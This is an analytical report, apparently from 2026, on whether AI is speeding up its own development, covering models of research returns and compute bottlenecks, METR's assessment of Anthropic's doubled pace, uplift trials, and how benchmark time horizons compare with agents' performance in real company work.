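Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because human research has diminishing returns too. If software efficiency and cumulative research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median efficiency gain of 28% a year and assumes that the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grows about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises treating with great caution.

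Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for particular fields. Its central value for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For four other fields, its central estimates are:

- computer chess: 0.8
- linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints: 1.1
- the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs: 1.6
- programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form: 3.5

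Even the range for computer vision includes values at which growth would slow. The estimate also relies on a count of researchers, which ignores changes in their quality, and on the compute needed to train a model. But the loop depends partly on the compute needed to run a model, since that determines how many AI researchers can work at once on the available chips.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates upwards. Better fine-tuning and faster thinking multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. These adjustments are judgements, and without them the case for an r above 1 is much weaker.

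Newer figures for language models give a similar range. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows two- to threefold. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r between 1.0 and 3.3. But these companies have also used far more compute every year, so crediting all the progress to their staff overstates r.

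### Ideas may get harder to find faster than before

The parameter r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it may fall once hardware stops growing. In the past, each generation of larger computers made new methods practical, and researchers could pick the easiest ideas at every new scale. With a fixed number of chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. Forethought accepts that this could make diminishing returns much steeper.

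Adding AI researchers could also speed up research less than it does in the model. One reason is that people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. It might be severe for millions of copies of one AI model, since they would all have the same habits of thought.

Eventually r must fall to zero, because there is a physical limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Forethought replies that this limit is probably far above human level. Humans are just the first species that became intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason to think we are close to the best possible. AI developers will also probably use orders of magnitude more computation to train such systems than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training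 more efficient. This is a good argument that AI can improve well beyond human level, but a weaker argument that r would stay above 1 throughout that improvement.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers cannot simply think their way to a better model. They have to test ideas on chips, and AI labour may be a poor substitute for those chips. A standard formula for combining two inputs is

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

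R is research output, L is labour and C is compute for experiments. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = √(L·C), so more labour always raises output, but less than proportionally. When σ is 0, R equals whichever input is scarcer. The table shows how much output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

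| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2× | 10× | 1,000× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0 (strict complements) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Under Cobb-Douglas, fixing compute halves the effective value of r. Forethought also halves r to account for fixed hardware, lowering its range from 1–4 to 0.5–2, although it based this adjustment on judgement. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take just over three months at r = 2 and 85 years at r = 0.5.

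If the elasticity is below 1, no amount of AI labour can raise output above a certain ceiling. The main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains a given model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that size. The effective value of C then rises along with S, and so does the ceiling.

AI that does AI research could make growth super-exponential only if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that labour and compute are strong substitutes in its baseline model. But in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution is about 0, meaning that more labour can't make up for a lack of compute. The data are limited, and Cunningham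 and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, which supports the more optimistic model. Forethought adds that AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompts and fine-tuning, which need little compute.

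Many people in the field expect less acceleration. Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not bring enormous speed-ups.

An elasticity of exactly 0 is hard to believe, however. It would mean that an extra researcher adds nothing when compute is the scarce input, yet the leading companies have kept hiring. Their hiring is only weak evidence that a hundred times as many researchers would be useful, though, because the table's middle row looks almost the same as Cobb-Douglas until labour has grown severalfold.

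The number of chips would not stay fixed in practice either, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which developers can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model but expect it to be slower than the software loop, because developers have to build data centres.

### Steps that AI cannot do

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up:

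speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does that 90% instantly, the whole job goes only ten times as fast, because people still take as long to do the rest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much of that work AI does per unit of compute. Raising efficiency alone helps less and less as the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck.

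The paper also criticises models that treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation dE/dt = k·S has this flaw if S rises only because more copies run on the same chips.

But the share of automated work can rise. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times, and reaching 100% removes the limit. A feedback loop that improves AI's capability as well as its efficiency could therefore overcome this limit, but its pace would depend on how soon AI could do the hardest tasks, such as choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment.

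Until then, progress could come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process whose cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part is initially half the cost, eliminating the part AI can improve only doubles the efficiency of the process. Improvement may accelerate for a while, but it stalls unless AI starts to improve the other part. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

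The explosion could also be narrow. The loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these could improve quickly while broader abilities lagged for lack of suitable training data. In that case, super-exponential growth in AI's ability to do AI research would not imply the same growth in its other abilities.

### Training takes time

Even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the next model to finish training, which can take months. The equations above leave out this delay because they treat S as improving continuously. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models it as a generation time, the time taken to go around the loop once. Capability can reach infinity on a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, there can be no such singularity,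 however much each generation improves on the last.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of a minimum time per generation. Suppose each generation doubles the software, the first takes three months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into 15 months. If no generation can take less than two weeks, progress reaches that limit after nine generations, at about month 13. Growth is then exponential again, with software doubling every two weeks, which people living through it would find hard to distinguish from an explosion.

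Developers can shorten training. Forethought suggests that if methods became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to make the model larger. Fast progress also gives developers more reason to finish early, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date on release. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new training run. Training time is therefore a strong objection to a literal singularity but a much weaker one to a period of super-exponential growth.

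### What should happen before full automation

The model is hard to test if it applies only after AI has taken over all the research. But a version in which both people and AI do research makes predictions about the years before then. The key quantity is the labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of human researchers.

Under Cobb-Douglas, with labour and compute equally important, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up it produces. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall AI progress to go twice as fast without faster growth in compute, because better methods are only one of the two sources of effective compute. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three, which requires a labour uplift of four to nine. If a company reported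 a large uplift but little change in the pace of progress, that would be consistent with the model and would suggest that compute or some unautomated step was holding research back.

The uplift also has to keep rising to sustain faster progress, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Suppose staff and experimental compute both grow 2.5-fold a year. The uplift would then have to multiply by about six every year to keep methods improving at twice the old rate. If it jumped to tenfold and stayed there, progress would speed up at first and then gradually return towards its old rate.

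This gives a way to settle a disagreement among experts. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others took the possibility of a dramatic acceleration seriously. An ordinary tool would give a one-time boost that fades, but a self-sustaining loop would produce an uplift that rises fast enough to keep shortening the doubling time, even if staff and compute grow no faster than before.

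Company budgets could provide another test. Under Cobb-Douglas, the shares of spending that go to research labour and experiments should stay constant as AI labour gets cheaper. If the two are strict complements, nearly all spending should shift to experiments. Companies do not publish these shares over time, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers.

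Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that each extra point on the ECI has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out, and that it is rising. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by seven every year, and a 9% gain by a little over three.

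The threshold depends heavily on r. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12 points to the index, as recent trends imply, a threshold of 15% corresponds to an r of about 1.4. At an r of 2, the threshold would be about 10%, and the measured 9% would almost reach it. At an r of 0.5, it would be nearly 50%.

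## Evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, researchers at the leading companies should be working much faster, and their models should be improving faster as a result. The most direct test so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR called the twofold estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

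### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of what it reviewed, which also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

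Outsiders can check very little of the case. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, which would have been the best public test of whether research itself had sped up. It also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

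METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The team does not seem to have set out to find this result, since Mowshowitz notes that they had not expected substantial acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the verdict to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

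### The slope of Anthropic's index

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released. METR found that this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. For time horizons, a change of that size would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months.

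The 95% interval allows for random error within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's index may understate how well the company was doing before October 2025, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

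One company can also speed up while the frontier as a whole does not. For example, a developer that is catching up with the leader will improve faster than the leader for a while. The public ECI was still on its trend of 14 points a year in November 2026, but it leaves out unreleased models, so a speed-up that began inside the companies could appear in it late.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction over the year. In April 2026, the company said that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. In August, it publicly reported a gain that was large but still short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one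 of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates draw on overlapping data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

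### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra's essay uses the published result to calculate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has roughly doubled overall progress.

Overall progress here means growth in effective compute, which is the sum of g_C, the growth rate of training compute, and g_A, the growth rate of the efficiency of methods. If the sum doubles while g_C stays the same, methods have to improve m times as fast, where

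m = 2 + g_C/g_A

The value of m is 3 if compute and methods contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contribute twice as much as compute. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which the essay widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. However, m could be higher, at about 3.5, if training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold.

This step assumes that higher scores reflect more effective compute. If Anthropic had simply become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in its benchmarks, scores could rise twice as fast even if its methods in general improved much less. This is a real possibility, because METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks and says the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

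Cotra then gives labour and experimental compute equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, so the uplift is the square of m, or 4 to 9, provided that experimental compute is no higher than it would have been anyway. More generally, if labour has a weight of a, the uplift has to be m^(1/a):

| Weight of labour (a) | Uplift needed if m is 2 | Uplift needed if m is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
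| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The form of the equation matters even more than the weight. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute is 0.5, adding labour alone can't quite double the pace of research. Either AI labour can replace compute more easily than that, or something besides labour contributed to the speed-up.

Because ideas get harder to find, the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. In the last step, Cotra allows for this by raising the estimate of today's uplift to about 10, while calling it very uncertain. The adjustment could be much larger. If the uplift has to multiply by about six every year, as in the earlier example of a company whose staff and experimental compute grow 2.5-fold, an uplift of 4 would have to reach 10 after six months, and an uplift of 9 would have to reach 22. If ideas are getting harder to find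 more slowly than this model implies, the original 4 to 9 may still be enough.

A tenfold uplift in this sense is a very strong claim. It is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast, as well as writing code ten times as fast. A team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people. Cotra says Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure.

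### Why more code need not mean more research

Anthropic's figures on code are even larger. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Citing a securities filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level.

We can estimate the effect on research output by assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that output depends equally on code and on everything else, again in the Cobb-Douglas form. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8), and 45 times as much code gives 6.7 times as much. That is in the middle of Cotra's range, but only if a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024.

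The growth in Anthropic's code output probably overstates how much AI has sped up its research. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, finished work contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when developers could use AI. People also write things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as an extra chart or a tool they will use once. And much of Anthropic's code goes into products, which do little for research.

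If AI uses twice as many lines for the same function, and half of those functions add almost nothing, then useful code is up about 11 times instead of 45, and research is up 3.4 times. If coding was also only a quarter of the work to begin with, research is up 1.8 times. The filing is consistent with all of these figures.

In the extreme case where every research idea needs a fixed amount of code, making coding instant would free half of each researcher's time and at most double the research, and any additional code would not help. The abrupt rise from 8 to 45 times is also a reason for caution. The two figures have different baselines, but if the amount of code closely tracked research productivity, researchers would have become more than twice as productive within about three months. It seems more likely that the way people produce code changed.

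A better measure would be the share of research that AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The rise is steep, but work led by Claude can't yet account for an uplift of 4 or more. If people led as much work as before and Claude's 26% came on top, the total would be only 1.35 times as large (1/0.74). Most of an uplift of 4 or more would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

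### What happens when researchers measure the speed-up

METR has evidence that people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up, which makes the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report weaker support for Cotra's estimate. In a trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

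The slowdown result is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker. METR (2026) ran a larger trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original study now needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and the largest saving in either, 38% less time, would mean working only 1.6 times as fast.

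METR thinks these results understate the speedup, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour). Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, so the data missed those gains. Developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

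Surveys have a different weakness, which can bias the answer in either direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) judged the survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. By the same standard, informal reports from Anthropic cannot show that the uplift from AI is large.

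A person who reports a 12-fold speed-up may also be answering a different question from Cotra's. Someone who builds a tool in one hour instead of twelve saves eleven hours only if they would have built it without AI. Otherwise, the gain is the value of the tool.

A newer design avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

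Because this compares two generations of AI with each other, it measures how fast the uplift is growing, which the feedback model depends on, but not the total uplift. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. If the uplift grew by the same factor every four months, it would multiply by almost six in a year. However, this was a single task, and AI should help most with tasks like this one, where a clock immediately shows whether an idea has worked.

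### Could extra compute explain it?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also use compute to run experiments, and a company can give them more of it without making its training runs larger. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for this extra compute.

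Researchers who can write code faster have more ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55·C^0.45

where L is labour and C is compute for experiments. If C rises in the same proportion as L, the pace rises in that proportion too. Tripling the pace of progress then takes an uplift of only 3, whereas it would take 7.4 without the extra compute. Labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves 44% for AI.

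The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get the chips. Unless it buys more, it has to take chips for experiments away from training or paying customers. If labour tripled but experimental compute rose to only 1.7 times its previous level, AI's share would be 57%. Anthropic's actual allocation is not public, and METR did not verify it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

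The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made researchers faster, neither gain would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could still be right. The source of the gain still matters for a forecast, because AI labour can keep improving, but a company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until it has none left to move. After that, its experimental compute can grow no faster than its total compute.

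### One step up or continuing acceleration

One unusually good model could also double progress for a single year. Suppose an index normally gains 14 points a year, and one release adds an extra 12. The index gains 26 points that year, almost 1.9 times the usual amount, then 14 again the next year. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this explanation, with a jump at Claude Mythos and the same slope before and after it. The unreleased models make this explanation much harder to defend, because they continue the steeper line. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

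The pace probably did rise, but a single rise does not make progress super-exponential. METR's published comparison has one slope before October 2025 and one after, so it cannot show whether Anthropic was moving faster in October 2026 than in January. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the record of AI's part in it is even shorter.

A doubled pace doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either. Progress on the ECI nearly doubled its pace in 2024, and Popst notes in a comment on the Alignment Forum that this was at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. Popst suggests that developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, and that the faster progress will last only until they finish. Some of the latest speedup could likewise have happened without AI doing the research.

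The best argument for continuing acceleration is that the uplift seems to be growing quickly. On the assumptions above, it has to grow about sixfold every year to sustain a doubled pace, and faster to raise the pace further. The fixed-task pilot implies growth of almost sixfold a year. Taken at face value, that is about enough to keep Anthropic at a doubled pace, but not enough to keep raising it. The estimate comes from one task and two models, so the true figure could easily be above or below the threshold.

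The public evidence better supports a single step up in pace, but that step may not be finished. AI systems that are better at research can help build still better ones, whereas the 2024 speed-up had no obvious way of causing another. Claude's share of Anthropic's research was also still rising steeply in August. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, although Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

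## How far test results carry over to real work

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast applies only to well-specified tasks. Research and most other paid work is less well specified, so AI systems may do worse at work than on tests. A forecast depends on whether they only perform worse at work or also improve more slowly there.

Suppose the time horizon at work is always the test horizon divided by a fixed number G. Work then follows the same curve as the tests, with a delay:

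delay = log2(G) × doubling time

If G is 33 and horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is 18 months. This is a gap in level. If horizons take longer to double at work than on tests, there is also a gap in growth rate, and G keeps growing. For example, if horizons doubled every 3.6 months on tests and every 7.2 months at work, G would double every 7.2 months, and a forecaster who relied on the test curve would be further off every year. Progress could be super-exponential on tests and only exponential at work.

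### What METR's tests leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically. METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole rather than with automatic checks, the agents scored substantially lower. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or fail in an untested case, and someone has to fix it before a company can use it.

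The human times also come from newcomers to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to between 7 and 24 minutes of an experienced insider's work.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that they were similar for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models have poor vision. Time horizons may not apply to some work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR does not explain this result in its note.

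Most of this evidence concerns how well models perform at a given time rather than how fast they improve. METR found exponential trends in other domains too, though the time horizons differed. Kwa and colleagues also gave their tasks a rough score for messiness. As Todd points out, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is the best direct evidence against the view that models improve at different rates on tests and real work, but it covers models only up to March 2025, and none of the tasks were as messy as original research.

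Since then, developers have had more opportunity to make test results improve faster than performance on real work. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, and benchmarks contain the same kind of task. This may be why the acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and maths. The choice of test tasks could also widen the gap. METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within one or two years, which probably leaves out the work on which progress is slowest.

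METR (2026) thinks agents may do well on tests of AI research by finding good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems, without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. In November, METR tried tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of testing cannot show how fast models are catching up on such tasks.

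### How reliable the work has to be

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that there are no data at 95% or 99% success. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

METR's fitted curve does imply a horizon for every success rate p:

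t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The table applies it to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for two plausible values of the slope β.

| Success rate | Horizon if β is 1 | Horizon if β is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| 95% | 2.1 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |

The lower rows are extrapolations. But if β stays the same from one model to the next, the time horizon in every row doubles at the same pace, and at the current rate, models reach a given horizon 24 to 30 months later at a 99% success rate than at 50%. METR expects roughly this, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

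The reliability a job needs depends on how easy the work is to check. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its two-hour tasks, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each attempt. The agent saves an average of one hour per task before review and 40 minutes after it. If the review takes an hour, the agent saves no time. If nobody can review the work, errors compound. At 80% reliability, ten tasks in a row all succeed only 11% of the time, compared with 90% at 99% reliability.

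### OpenAI's records of its own agents

The best public data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
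|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in September and updated it for the November comparison. The September version used agent sessions from everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The human times are estimates.

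Staff chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed, which could have shifted the results substantially. At the rates above, agents would succeed 52% of the time if half their work were monitoring and half were serving code. If monitoring rose to 80% of the work, they would succeed 68% of the time without having improved. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because OpenAI reported in September that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. In that case, agents may have improved more than the success rates suggest.

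Counting only unaided successes is also a strict standard. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months before the September post involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might have rescued a failing agent or just saved time, and METR's tests allow neither.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly even at these success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. But in interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

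### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that these data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam says that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score the results, and that forecasters relied on benchmarks only because nobody had published data from real work.

Naam divides a model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks, estimated from its ECI score, by the 80% horizon in a company's own work. For models matched to the company's own, the test horizon is 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam takes Google's internal horizon from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google when Naam uses the best model available on September 1, which has an estimated test horizon of 26.7 hours. These ratios correspond to internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

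Naam also compares the internal data with the original *AI 2027* scenario and gets ratios of 111 and 114. These partly reflect errors in the scenario, since progress has been slower than predicted even on benchmarks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to 75% in July.

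In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections.

**The ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons.** This is a serious problem for the ratio of 133, which relies on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The original formula linking the ECI to time horizons came from models with horizons of about three hours or less, so that estimate is a long extrapolation. Applying METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons gives an estimate of about 7 to 10 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing that by 12 minutes gives a ratio between 33 and 50, so even if the objection is right, the ratio is still about 33 or more.

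Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and Naam uses little of its data because the company has not published comparable figures. If Anthropic's models led the field in September, comparing them with OpenAI's internal work would be unfair, but the matched ratios avoid this problem. For Anthropic to have no gap, its agents' internal horizon would have to be about 33 times OpenAI's, a lead of 18 months at the current doubling time. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and development does not establish whether the company is that far ahead, because "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision.

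**Some of the logged tasks may have been impossible.** METR removes broken tasks, but a researcher can ask an agent to do something impossible. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and an agent with any other failures would have no 80% horizon.

The gap in level also depends on whose time OpenAI estimated. If its estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, 12 minutes of that person's work could take a newcomer one to three and a half hours, judging by the contractors who worked on METR's software. That would account for a factor of 5 to 18 of the 33-fold gap. The tests and the internal data would then largely agree about what the agents can do, though the agents would be no more useful to OpenAI.

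A ratio of working times can also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the same is true at OpenAI, a model should need only a small improvement to move from a 12-minute horizon to a 30-minute one.

### Is the gap widening?

Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, this gap in growth rate would be a much stronger objection to the test-based forecasts than the ratio of 33.

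We can use OpenAI's published figures for a rough check. We draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two bands). To allow for impossible tasks, we divide the success rates by the share of tasks that were possible.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
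|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

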